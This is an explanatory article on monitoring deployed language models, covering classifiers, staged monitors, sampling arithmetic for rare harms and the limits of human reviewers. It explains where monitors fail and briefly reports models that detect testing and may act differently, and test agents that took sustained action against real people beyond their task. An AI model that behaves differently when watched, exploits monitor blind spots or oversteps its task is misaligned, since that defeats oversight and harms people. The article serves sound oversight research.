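# AI-assisted monitoring of deployed language models at scale

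## What monitoring a deployed language model involves

Monitoring a deployed language model means tracking what the model does while people use it and stepping in when something goes wrong. A language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that writes text in reply to text. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. A model is *deployed* once somebody relies on it for real work, whether the public, a paying business or the staff of the company that built it. Many deployed models now run as *agents*, which carry out a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line, and a person may check on them only at the end.

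Popular services handle far more conversations than any staff could read, so developers use other AI systems, called *monitors*, to do most of the reading. A monitor reads conversations and agent runs and puts a *flag* on those that may need action. Human staff see a small share of the total, and software picks most of that share.

### Why tests before release fall short

Developers test their models before release, and the tests catch many problems. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives several reasons why they cannot catch everything. The tests mostly take place in controlled settings, and real users' inputs vary far more than any list of test questions. A model can also respond differently to the same input on different occasions, so passing a test once does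 not guarantee that it will pass again. Some models have detected that they were being tested, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently outside tests.

Stein and Dunlop (2024) point out in *Safe beyond sale* that a model's performance can also change when somebody connects it to a browser or a calculator, and the results of two AI systems interacting are hard to foresee. Testing a model on high-school exam questions reveals little about how it will affect society. Still, Rao and colleagues call testing before release valuable, and they want findings from real use to improve the next round of tests.

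### What the record contains

The unit of monitoring is the *interaction*, which is one conversation with a model or one run of an agent, including everything the agent read, wrote and did. The record of a conversation typically contains the user's messages, the model's replies, the time and an account identifier. It may also contain standing instructions from the business that runs the service, such as an instruction to discuss only cooking.

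An agent produces a longer record, which includes each *tool call* (such as running a command, opening a page or sending an email) and its result. The record may also include the *chain of thought*, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts. The monitor is now commonly a language model too, and it reviews the agent's actions, its chain of thought, or both, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

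The record covers only what happens within the service. It can show that a model wrote a threatening letter, but not whether anyone sent it. Stein and Dunlop treat information about actual harm as a separate category, which someone has to collect by other means.

### One conversation, from log to action

Suppose a small firm sells shopkeepers a writing assistant that runs on a language model the firm rents through a cloud provider. A user asks the assistant for a polite letter from a bank inviting customers to confirm their details, then for twenty variants, and then for a more alarming one.

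The provider's servers log each message and reply. A *classifier*, a model that sorts text into categories, reads the messages as they arrive and lets the first one through, because banks do send such letters. Later, a second monitor reads the whole conversation and flags it as probable fraud.

A single flag may not lead to much action. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models for business customers on its Azure cloud, looks for patterns, including how often harmful content appears in a customer's traffic and how severe it is. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, describes a similar arrangement in an early account, *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*. Rules and thresholds trigger automated actions, and staff review borderline cases. Staff also audit the classifiers, which matters because a classifier that has become inaccurate will keep producing flags that look normal.

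If an account crosses the threshold, a person may review the conversation. At Microsoft, only authorised employees may open flagged text, and they need a secured workstation and a team manager's approval. For services located in the European Economic Area, the reviewers are also located there. The reviewer confirms the flag or corrects a false alarm, for example when the user trains bank staff to spot fraud. Some customers have Microsoft's approval for a modified form of abuse monitoring, which does not include human review.

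If the reviewer confirms the abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, which here is the firm with the writing assistant. The firm may not know which of its users wrote the letters. Anthropic suggests that businesses attach a user ID to each request, scrambled by a one-way function, so that Anthropic can trace a violation to one user without learning who that person is. The business can then warn the user, slow the account down or suspend it. Somebody might also report the fraud to the bank or the police.

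Finally, the developer can fix the problem by adding the conversation to its classifiers' training data or by changing how it trains the model itself. At Anthropic, one team works on usage policy, model training, testing, live enforcement and the search for new kinds of misuse, so the misuse it discovers can inform policy and training.

### Blocking now or reviewing later

People often use "monitoring" for both of the activities in that story, but they are different. The classifier could have stopped a reply before the user saw it, while the second monitor could only respond afterwards.

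Microsoft separates content filtering from abuse monitoring. Its content filter checks text as it passes through and includes classifiers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, each with four severity levels. A polite phishing message that impersonates a bank fits none of those four categories. Abuse monitoring looks for patterns and uses human reviewers.

Blocking prevents the harm, but it has to rely on the conversation so far and finish within the time a user will wait. Each error also immediately affects a user who may have asked for nothing wrong. Review afterwards can consider the whole interaction and the same user's earlier ones. The delay is often tolerable for a chatbot, because a person still has to act on the text, but much less so for an agent, which can delete a database or send a payment before anyone reviews what it did. Taylor and colleagues therefore describe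 blocking an agent's actions before they cause harm as a core approach, and reconstructing incidents as the other part of oversight.

### What monitors look for

The bank letter is a case of misuse, in which the model does what the user asks but the user intends harm. Stein and Dunlop give a more serious example, noting that some companies scan chats to find and close the accounts of state-backed hackers.

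A model may misbehave even when its user has done nothing wrong. In August 2026, UK AISI reported that agents being tested for hacking skills had taken sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. The agents had internet access because a real attacker would have it. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes that followed, including tighter limits on internet access and monitoring of the tests as they run. OpenAI looks for this kind of misconduct with several layers of automated checks that lead up to a human response. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) treats traffic inside the company separately from customers' use.

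Deployed models also make honest mistakes. An agent told to clear out old files might delete a current one, or a chatbot might invent a court case. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists mistakes alongside unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies as things that good monitoring can detect. Mistakes can be hard to distinguish from the other two, because in a log of commands a deleted file looks the same whether the agent misread its instructions or disregarded them. The difference matters because a misreading calls for a repair, while disregard casts doubt on everything else the agent did.

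Some harms are visible only across many interactions. In click fraud, for example, agents posing as customers click on advertisements thousands of times, but any one click looks harmless. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes how Anthropic has a model summarise individual interactions and then summarise the summaries, which can reveal such patterns. Harmful patterns can also arise without anyone intending them. If many employers screen job applications with the same few models, a bias that looks minor in one company's records could shut the same applicants out everywhere.

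Rao and colleagues use "monitoring" even more broadly. Their six categories include whether the service stays up, whether it complies with regulations and whether it is good for people at large.

### Who holds the records

An organization can monitor a model's interactions only if it has access to them, and that access depends on which part of the deployment it runs. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) distinguishes the developer that builds a model, the host on whose servers it runs and the business that builds an application on it. For ChatGPT, OpenAI is all three. Duolingo Max, a language-learning product, runs on OpenAI's GPT-4, so Duolingo receives its users' data, and the model's host also receives and processes it. The French developer Mistral has offered its Mistral Large model through Microsoft's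 servers, which makes Microsoft the host.

A host may not be free to read the records it holds, because users and application businesses often expect it to keep out of their conversations. Hosts may still process the data anonymously for safety or commercial reasons. Monitoring by hosts is more limited for *open-weight* models, which anyone can download. A company that runs one on rented servers still has a host, but when someone runs one on a private machine, no outside party sees the interactions.

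Regulators and independent researchers normally have none of these records except what the law requires companies to report. In 2024, Stein and Dunlop wrote that AI companies had declined to commit to sharing information voluntarily with public bodies. Researchers have to rely instead on estimates of web traffic and conversations that users donate.

Governments should not necessarily have access to all usage data. Stein and Dunlop themselves warn that government scanning of people's chats limits political freedom, and they liken the extreme case to the much-criticised proposals to scan WhatsApp messages on users' own devices. One possible compromise they mention is to limit usage monitoring to businesses that deploy autonomous agents or work in high-risk industries. That would protect private chats but miss whatever people do in them.

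### How to score a monitor

Suppose a monitor reads 1,000 conversations, of which 20 are truly harmful. The figures are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of all conversations that are harmful, here 20 of 1,000, or 2%. *Recall* is the share of harmful conversations that the monitor flags, here 18 of 20, or 90%. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless conversations that it flags, here 49 of 980, or 5%. *Precision* is the share of flagged conversations that are harmful, here 18 of 67, or about 27%. Almost three in four of the flags that reviewers receive are therefore false alarms, even though the monitor catches 90% of harmful conversations and flags only 5% of harmless ones.

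Plain accuracy is a poor guide here because a monitor that never flagged anything would still classify 98% of these conversations correctly. *Coverage*, the share of all interactions that the monitor reads, also matters. It was 100% in the example. If the monitor had read a random half of the conversations, it would have caught about nine of the 20.

A company can measure precision much more easily than recall. Its reviewers learn the precision by working through the 67 flags, provided they judge each one correctly. The two missed conversations are among the 933 unflagged ones, which nobody has a reason to open, so estimating recall takes extra work, such as reading a sample of unflagged conversations or planting known cases.

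### How the calls for monitoring arose

Early calls for monitoring covered more than conversations. In July 2023, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argued in *Keeping an eye on AI* that the UK government should track AI roughly as it tracks inflation, but lacked the means to do so. The institute defined monitoring as measurement repeated over time in a common format, a definition it took from a 2021 paper by Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark on why governments should monitor AI development. Much of the data it wanted concerned the industry, including computing power, numbers of users and documented accidents. It worried about depending on whatever companies chose to disclose. OpenAI, for example, had just withheld the size and training method of GPT-4, citing competition and safety.

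*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), published that October, scored developers on their openness. One indicator was whether a developer disclosed a mechanism for tracking how people use its model. A developer could earn the point by disclosing that it did not monitor a channel, so the score measured openness and gave little evidence of how closely the developer monitored use. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added a group of seven indicators on monitoring after release, including reporting protocols for misuse and coordination with governments.

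Stein and Dunlop focused on products already in use and took drug regulation as one of their models, since the US Food and Drug Administration keeps monitoring a medicine's effects after it reaches the market. In 2024, Stein and colleagues went on to list figures that governments could start asking for, including usage by sector and region, the purposes of requests to models, and how far applications let models use tools. A government could receive such totals without reading anyone's conversations.

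NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops on monitoring deployed AI systems in 2025, with about 200 outside experts. The resulting report by Rao and colleagues found agreement that monitoring is needed, but best practices, validated methods and even a common vocabulary were still at an early stage. The report covered only the AI system and the components around it. It left out measures of adoption and economic trends, which were much of what the Ada Lovelace Institute had wanted governments to track.

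By December 2026, UK AISI was asking how far such a system can be monitored. It calls this *monitorability*, the degree to which an observer can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Since May, Taylor and colleagues had tracked the properties underlying monitorability in the institute's tests of new models. They found that many were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

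## The arithmetic of volume, sampling and rare events

Simple arithmetic and probability show how far human reading falls short of what monitoring requires. Human reviewers can measure common problems better than one might expect, but they are very bad at catching rare ones.

### How much there is to read

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, counted about 2.6 billion messages a day from ChatGPT's users in June 2025, almost six times as many as a year earlier. The count covers only the free and paid consumer plans, not company or university plans or the API, through which other firms' software sends requests to OpenAI's models. By July, 700 million people were sending 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each.

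ChatGPT had 1.2 billion users by September 2026, according to OpenAI's recap of its developer conference, *DevDay 2026 の振り返り* (2026). The Chinese technology outlet 三易生活 reported the figure as weekly users in *OpenAI发布多个新品，ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿* (2026). If these users still averaged 26 messages a week, they would send more than 4.4 billion a day. That estimate may be too low, because OpenAI found in June 2026 that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start.

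If a conversation averages four or five messages, which is a guess, 4.4 billion messages a day amount to roughly one billion conversations.

Agents add much longer records. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes how OpenAI used about 10,000 coordinated agents to resolve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. The agents worked for 88 hours and generated 130 billion *tokens*, the pieces of text that a model handles, each about three-quarters of a word. One person reading full-time would need 3,500 to 4,500 years to read them all. OpenAI reported in 2026 that its API processes more than 15 billion tokens a minute, so the same quantity passes through it in under nine minutes, though that traffic includes customers' input as well as the models' output.

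### How many readers it would take

A reviewer who works for eight hours and spends just under a minute on each interaction can read 500 in a day. Reading one billion interactions a day would take two million reviewers, or 2.8 million if each works five days a week.

Even 500 a day is optimistic for careful work. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026), a study of automated scoring for spoken assistants, includes a rough internal estimate that a trained rater needs six to eight minutes to score a five-minute session on eight qualities. At that pace a reviewer finishes 60 to 80 sessions a day, and reviewing one billion a day would take 12 to 17 million people. Skimming text is faster than listening to a recording, and a check for harm may need fewer than eight scores, so two million reviewers is plausible for chat, but one minute is far too little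 time to review an agent's work from a whole afternoon.

The same problem exists inside the companies, even though there are far fewer users. Pistillo and colleagues report that in November 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. If checking the work took a fifth of the time the agents spent on it, each researcher would need more than a full workday every day just for checking.

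### What a random sample can show

Finding out whether a problem exists doesn't require reading every interaction. If a fraction *p* of all interactions contains some event, the chance that one randomly chosen interaction lacks it is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* of them all lack it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For small *p*, that chance falls to 5% when *n* reaches about 3/*p*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Reading 3/*p* random interactions therefore gives about a 95% chance of seeing the event at least once.

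The table applies this to a service with one billion interactions a day.

| Frequency of the event | Cases per day | Interactions to read for a 95% chance of seeing one | Reviewer-days at 500 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 3,000 | 6 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 300,000 | 600 |
| 1 in 10 million | 100 | 30 million | 60,000 |

For an event that occurs once in 100,000 interactions, 600 people could read the required sample in a day, or ten people could read it in about three months. A company with a hundred times the traffic needs a sample of the same size, as long as the sample is a small part of the total.

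The sample cannot stop the harm, because those 300,000 interactions would contain about three of the day's 10,000 cases, and the rest would go ahead unread. Three cases are also too few to show a trend, since chance could easily make the number one or six. Estimating the frequency to within about 20% takes around 100 cases, which means reading about 10 million interactions.

An event can happen many times a day even if a large random sample contains no cases of it. If reviewers read 300,000 random interactions from a day's billion and find no cases, they can be 95% confident that the event is rarer than one in 100,000, which still allows almost 10,000 cases that day. Some of the most serious misuse may happen only about once in a billion interactions. To have a 95% chance of finding a single case among a day's billion interactions, reviewers would have to read 950 million of them.

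These calculations assume that reviewers recognise the event when they see it. If they notice only half of the cases, the sample has to double. The calculations also assume that the sample is drawn at random from all conversations. Chatterji and colleagues drew about 1.1 million conversations, enough in principle for a 95% chance of including an event that occurs once in 370,000 conversations. But they left out banned accounts, deleted conversations, users under 18 and people who had opted out of sharing data for training. Those exclusions are reasonable in a study of ordinary use, but a sample meant to measure misuse would need the banned accounts most of all.

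### Why most flags are false

A monitor can read every interaction, which solves the coverage problem and creates a different one. Call the base rate *b*, the recall *r* and the false positive rate *f*. Out of *N* interactions, *N* × *b* are harmful, and the monitor correctly flags *N* × *b* × *r* of them. The other *N* × (1 − *b*) are harmless, and the monitor wrongly flags *N* × (1 − *b*) × *f*. Precision is the correct flags divided by all the flags, and *N* cancels:

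precision = (*b* × *r*) ÷ (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

In a hypothetical example, a good monitor with 95% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate screens one billion interactions, of which one in 100,000 is harmful. It flags 9,500 of the 10,000 harmful interactions and 999,990 of the 999,990,000 harmless ones. Its precision is 0.94%, so about 105 of every 106 flags are false alarms.

The monitor is still useful because it cuts the number of interactions a reviewer must read to find one harmful case from 100,000 to 106, on average. Reviewing all the flags takes about 2,000 people, compared with the two million needed to read every interaction.

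Better recall barely improves precision here. Even a monitor that caught all 10,000 cases would have a precision of only 0.99%, but cutting the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.01% raises precision to nearly 9%. For half of the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 105,000, close to the base rate. Rarer harms require even lower false positive rates, and developers do not know the base rate in advance. If the harm were ten times rarer than they assumed, the original monitor's precision would be under 0.1%.

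### Adding a second monitor

Developers therefore use *staged monitoring*, in which a monitor that needs little compute screens everything and passes what it flags to a more thorough one. Suppose the second monitor has 90% recall and a false positive rate of 1%. It keeps 8,550 of the 9,500 true flags and about 10,000 of the million false ones. Nearly half of what remains is harmful, and 37 people could review it at 500 items each per day. At seven minutes per item, which is more realistic for cases that may end in a suspended account, the work would take about 270 people.

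Adding the second monitor lowers recall. The first monitor missed 500 harmful interactions and the second dropped another 950, so together they catch 85.5% of the harmful interactions.

This calculation assumes that the two monitors err independently, meaning that a harmless interaction the first wrongly flags is no more likely than any other to be wrongly flagged by the second. That assumption is doubtful because a thriller writer's ransom note or a security teacher's sample phishing email looks harmful to almost any monitor, and the first stage collects such cases. The second monitor might wrongly keep, say, 30% of them instead of 1%.

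| Stage | Harmful | Harmless | Precision | Reviewers at 500 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 10,000 | 999,990,000 | 0.001% | 2,000,000 |
| First monitor | 9,500 | 999,990 | 0.94% | about 2,000 |
| Second monitor, independent errors | 8,550 | 10,000 | 46% | 37 |
| Second monitor, shared errors | 8,550 | 300,000 | 2.8% | about 620 |

The second monitor still helps, but far less than one would expect from its test scores. A developer has to test it on the interactions that the first monitor passes along, because its score on ordinary traffic is a poor guide to how well it handles them.

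Missing the same harmful cases matters more when both monitors read everything and a flag from either one counts. Independent monitors would then miss 5% of 10%, or 50 of the 10,000 harmful cases. If the second also misses everything that the first misses, 500 get through. (This arrangement would also produce about 11 million false flags a day, which is a good reason to run monitors one after the other.) Two monitors built on similar models or trained on the same examples are more likely to fail on the same cases. Pistillo and colleagues warn that a monitor may also share blind spots with the agent it oversees.

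Anthropic uses this kind of staged monitoring for agents inside the company. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from Anthropic's own reports that monitors on its most-used internal platform scan some 50 to 100 million transcripts a week and flag one or two in every thousand, or roughly 100,000. AI then filters and summarises these, leaving about 50 transcripts for people to read. If one flag in 100 were real, there would be 1,000 real cases a week, twenty times the number of transcripts people read. The AI stages may be very good at choosing the 50 that matter, but these counts alone are not enough to tell.

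The number of flags in some weeks can also be far above the average. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags needing human review, which would take nearly two years to clear at 50 a week. They grant that a company could review flags faster in an emergency, but doubt that it could speed up enough.

### What a full reading would cost

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes an Anthropic system that groups conversations by topic and summarises them without anyone reading the originals. A run over 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each. At that price, a billion conversations a day would cost about $488,000 daily, or $178 million a year. Two million reviewers on an assumed $100 a day would cost $200 million a day, about 400 times as much.

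The $48.81 price dates from 2024, and models have changed greatly since. It also paid for summaries of chats, which are easier to produce than careful judgements of whether an agent exceeded its instructions. But a developer can reserve those judgements for flagged cases. If the second monitor cost a hundred times as much per interaction as Clio, running it on the first monitor's million flags would add only about $49,000 a day.

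Microsoft's *Technical approach for classifying human-AI interactions at scale* shows that automated reading on this scale is practical, at least for simple questions. It describes language models labelling hundreds of millions of sampled, anonymised Bing Chat conversations a week by topic, user expertise and satisfaction. The engineers also tried several ways to cut costs. Submitting requests in bulk roughly halved the price, but results could take 24 hours, too slow to catch an agent's misbehaviour as it happens. Truncating long conversations saved tokens but risked losing the part that mattered. When the model classified ten conversations at once, 15–20% of the topic labels changed between repeated runs of the same prompt.

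Many such changes would cancel out in a chart of popular topics, but a monitor for rare harm has much less room for error. In the example above, a false positive rate of 0.1% made false flags far outnumber true ones. A saving on computing that makes labels unstable could therefore add more to the cost of human review than it saves.

### The argument from scale

Apart from its price today, automated reading is easier to scale than human reading. Every interaction takes computing to produce, and a monitor needs computing roughly in proportion to what it reads, so a developer that sets aside a fixed share of its computing for monitors can keep reading everything as traffic grows. A human review team grows only by finding and training new staff, and it would have had to grow almost sixfold to read the same share of ChatGPT's messages in June 2025 as in June 2024.

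Having people read conversations has other drawbacks that get worse with volume. As Tamkin and colleagues point out, the work is repetitive, the content can be distressing, and any conversation a person reads may be one the user thought was private.

Automated review also lets a small human team cover more sessions. In *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents*, having three people rate each of 100 voice sessions a week takes about 35 hours, while using two AI judges instead costs a few dollars. The paper describes 1,000 sessions a week as feasible without hiring more raters if people check a tenth of the sessions and rate the two most contentious qualities themselves.

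Social media platforms have had this problem for longer. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) simulated tweets, AI detection and human reviewers to test how much staffing matters. The staff numbers that platforms report were too small to reduce people's exposure to hate substantially. AI-guided review could prevent most engagement with hateful posts, at a cost below the maximum regulatory fines. The simulation assumed a slower review process than platforms probably use, so it may overstate the staff required. Even so, the paper found that once AI can detect hateful posts, moderation is limited by the number of people available to act on them.

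### The filter that nobody has fully checked

The main objection to such a process is that human reviewers judge only what software selects for them. If a monitor misses some kind of harm, the reviewers never see an example, and their records look the same as if the harm did not exist. Pistillo and colleagues list this filtering as one way human oversight is weakening. They note that Anthropic did not extensively evaluate its summarising and human review steps, and that OpenAI lists reliability standards for its reviewers as future work. The monitors also do not read everything, and OpenAI claims coverage only of "most" deployment settings.

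In the two-stage example, 1,450 harmful interactions go unflagged each day among nearly a billion, or about one in 690,000. By the sampling rule, reviewers checking the filter would have to read about 2.1 million unflagged interactions for a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful one. That is more than 4,000 reviewer-days, or about 17 people working for a year, which a large developer could afford. Estimating the number of misses to within 20% would take about 69 million readings. That is far less likely to happen, and the monitor would have changed long before the reviewers finished.

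A smaller check can still be informative. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026) covers about 350,000 conversations between an AI coach and people in therapy. Software scored every conversation. Clinicians reviewed both flagged and unflagged conversations and confirmed low quality about four times as often in the flagged ones.

That ratio shows that the filter works, but the filter could still miss many problems. Suppose the software had flagged a tenth of the conversations. If problems were four times as common in those as in the rest, the flagged tenth would contain only about 31% of all the problems, and the software would have missed the other 69%. The same calculation applies to other monitors, but the figure does not, because low quality is a vaguer and probably much more common fault than serious misuse.

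Developers can estimate recall with much less effort by planting known cases. If a developer inserts 300 harmful examples into ordinary traffic and the system catches 95% of them, the margin of error is only about 2.5 percentage points. The US Transportation Security Administration uses the same method at airports, projecting images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws in agents' work and counting how many get past both the monitors and the people. They caution that such tests probably overstate the system's performance, because reviewers and models both behave differently when they suspect a test.

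Planted cases also test a monitor only on harms that somebody has thought of, so a monitor that catches every planted fraud may still miss a kind of harm that nobody at the company foresaw. Reading a random sample can reveal such harms, but only those common enough to appear in the few hundred thousand interactions that people have time to read.

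## Experiments on human reviewers, with and without AI help

Experiments on attention suggest that even a team large enough to read every flag will miss some of the harmful cases it opens, and will miss a larger share of them when they are rare.

### Missing what is rare

Psychologists study this problem with visual search tasks, in which a person looks at one picture after another and reports whether each contains a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts the first such experiment, by Wolfe and colleagues. People missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when one in a hundred did. This tendency to miss more targets when they are rare is called the *low-prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that trained radiologists and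 airport screeners are prone to it too.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. The rarity of targets had no reliable effect on people's ability to tell them from other things, but it changed how much evidence people wanted before reporting one. The standardised size of that change was 1.8, and researchers usually call 0.8 large. Smaller studies reported bigger changes, so the true figure may be lower.

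To see what a higher threshold does, suppose a reviewer reads 1,000 conversations, of which 10 are harmful, and forms an impression of how suspicious each one looks. Scores for harmful and harmless conversations each follow a bell curve, with the harmful ones averaging three standard deviations higher. The reviewer reports every conversation that scores above some threshold.

| Threshold | Harmful missed (of 10) | Harmless reported (of 990) | Total errors |
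|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway between the two averages | 0.7 | 66 | 67 |
| One standard deviation higher | 3.1 | 6 | 9 |

The higher threshold cuts total errors by more than four-fifths, so it is a sensible choice if all errors are equally bad. But it misses almost a third of the harm.

Boredom may matter as well. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026), Dewis, Hout and colleagues had 60 people each search 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the displays, participants reported whether they had been thinking about something else. In most analyses, mind wandering explained most of the low-prevalence effect.

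The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including forcing people to slow down and having two people search together. Only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on each answer, increased detection, but they also increased false alarms.

For monitoring, this finding gives software filtering a benefit besides saving time, because harmful cases are much more common in a filtered queue than in raw traffic, where reviewers would hardly ever see one. The same finding is a problem for anyone who checks the filter by reading a random sample of unflagged interactions, because harmful cases are rarest there.

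But reading conversations differs from searching pictures, and reviewers' standards could also drift toward flagging more. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items into categories without being told whether they were right. As examples of one category became rarer, people began to include milder ones. A fraud reviewer who seldom sees real fraud might likewise start to count pushy sales emails. Feedback after every answer prevents this drift but strengthens the low-prevalence effect, so laboratory studies that give such feedback may overstate how much working reviewers miss.

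### Trusting the monitor's verdict

A reviewer may see the monitor's verdict along with the conversation. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's verdict without enough checking, can then lead the reviewer to follow wrong advice or to overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it.

Recent experiments have found modest rates of the first kind of error, automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, found a rate of about 7%, although AI help improved performance overall. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent, but there were too few cases to be sure. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public. Participants made an identification, received advice from an AI system and could then change their answer. The rate of automation bias was 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other.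 Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice.

That opposite error could be more serious for a monitoring team. When most flags are false alarms, reviewers soon learn that dismissing a flag is usually right, and they may dismiss the real ones too.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. If reviewers can confirm an AI verdict with one click but have to write a paragraph to overturn it, they will probably leave too many wrong verdicts in place.

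These rates depend heavily on who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, while the other four all used experts on tasks that suited their expertise. This suggests that trained reviewers who care about the result may be less prone to automation bias.

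### Approving an agent's actions

Coding agents often ask users for permission before running a command, so each user helps monitor the agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93% and described *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

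A high approval rate proves little on its own, since most commands are harmless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests they pay more attention to a plan than to the individual commands that carry it out.

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During each session, the text of one permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while an automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

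The testers and the classifier made many of the same errors. The classifier let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers caught only six of those. They would have caught about 16 if their errors had been unrelated to the classifier's. In this test, having a person click through requests added very little to the classifier.

The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own code at risk, and they might have been more careful in their real work. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was about to replace these requests with the classifier. But many users had already stopped reviewing each command. About 62% had at some point turned off the permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. OpenAI made a change similar to Anthropic's in Codex, its own coding agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous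 human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second agent that approves or denies actions in the user's place. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Checking finished work is difficult too. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a hidden defect but passed the automatic checks, which participants knew covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at four or five out of five.

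Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Seeing an obvious defect seemed to make them more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after an obvious one, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. These samples are small, but the result is consistent with the fall in vigilance among the Claude Code testers.

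Supervision helps in some settings. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested people on websites with manipulative designs, such as hidden terms. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the design when supervising an AI agent than when browsing themselves, mainly because they were cautious and often stopped the agent when it did something unexpected. But they also paid less attention to the rest of the page. Showing them more information from the agent may not solve that problem, because several of the software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) skipped or gave up on the reasoning that agents displayed.

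### Giving reviewers an AI assistant

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tested whether a model could help people find mistakes in code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, they trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to write critiques. Contractors created test cases by inserting subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than other contractors did, even though those contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent around 50 minutes on each example.

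CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors who started from its critiques found about as many real bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer false ones. They commonly deleted its comments but less often added their own, so they improved precision much more than recall.

In the Google DeepMind study *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked which kind of AI help works best. Raters judged the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. An AI rater judged 87.7% of them correctly, and a majority vote of human raters 80.6%. But people did better on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, scoring 71.3% to the AI's 60.5%. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

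The researchers then showed different groups of people different parts of the AI's work. On the hard sentences, seeing its search results and quoted evidence raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. Also seeing its reasoning and verdict helped people when the AI was right but misled them when it was wrong, so it produced no reliable gain. The combined system reached 91.3% accuracy when people saw only the evidence and a majority vote decided the hard sentences.

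After raters from the same pool had more practice, the evidence no longer helped them. Their unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and seeing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them perform worse. An assistant that helps new reviewers could therefore hinder experienced ones.

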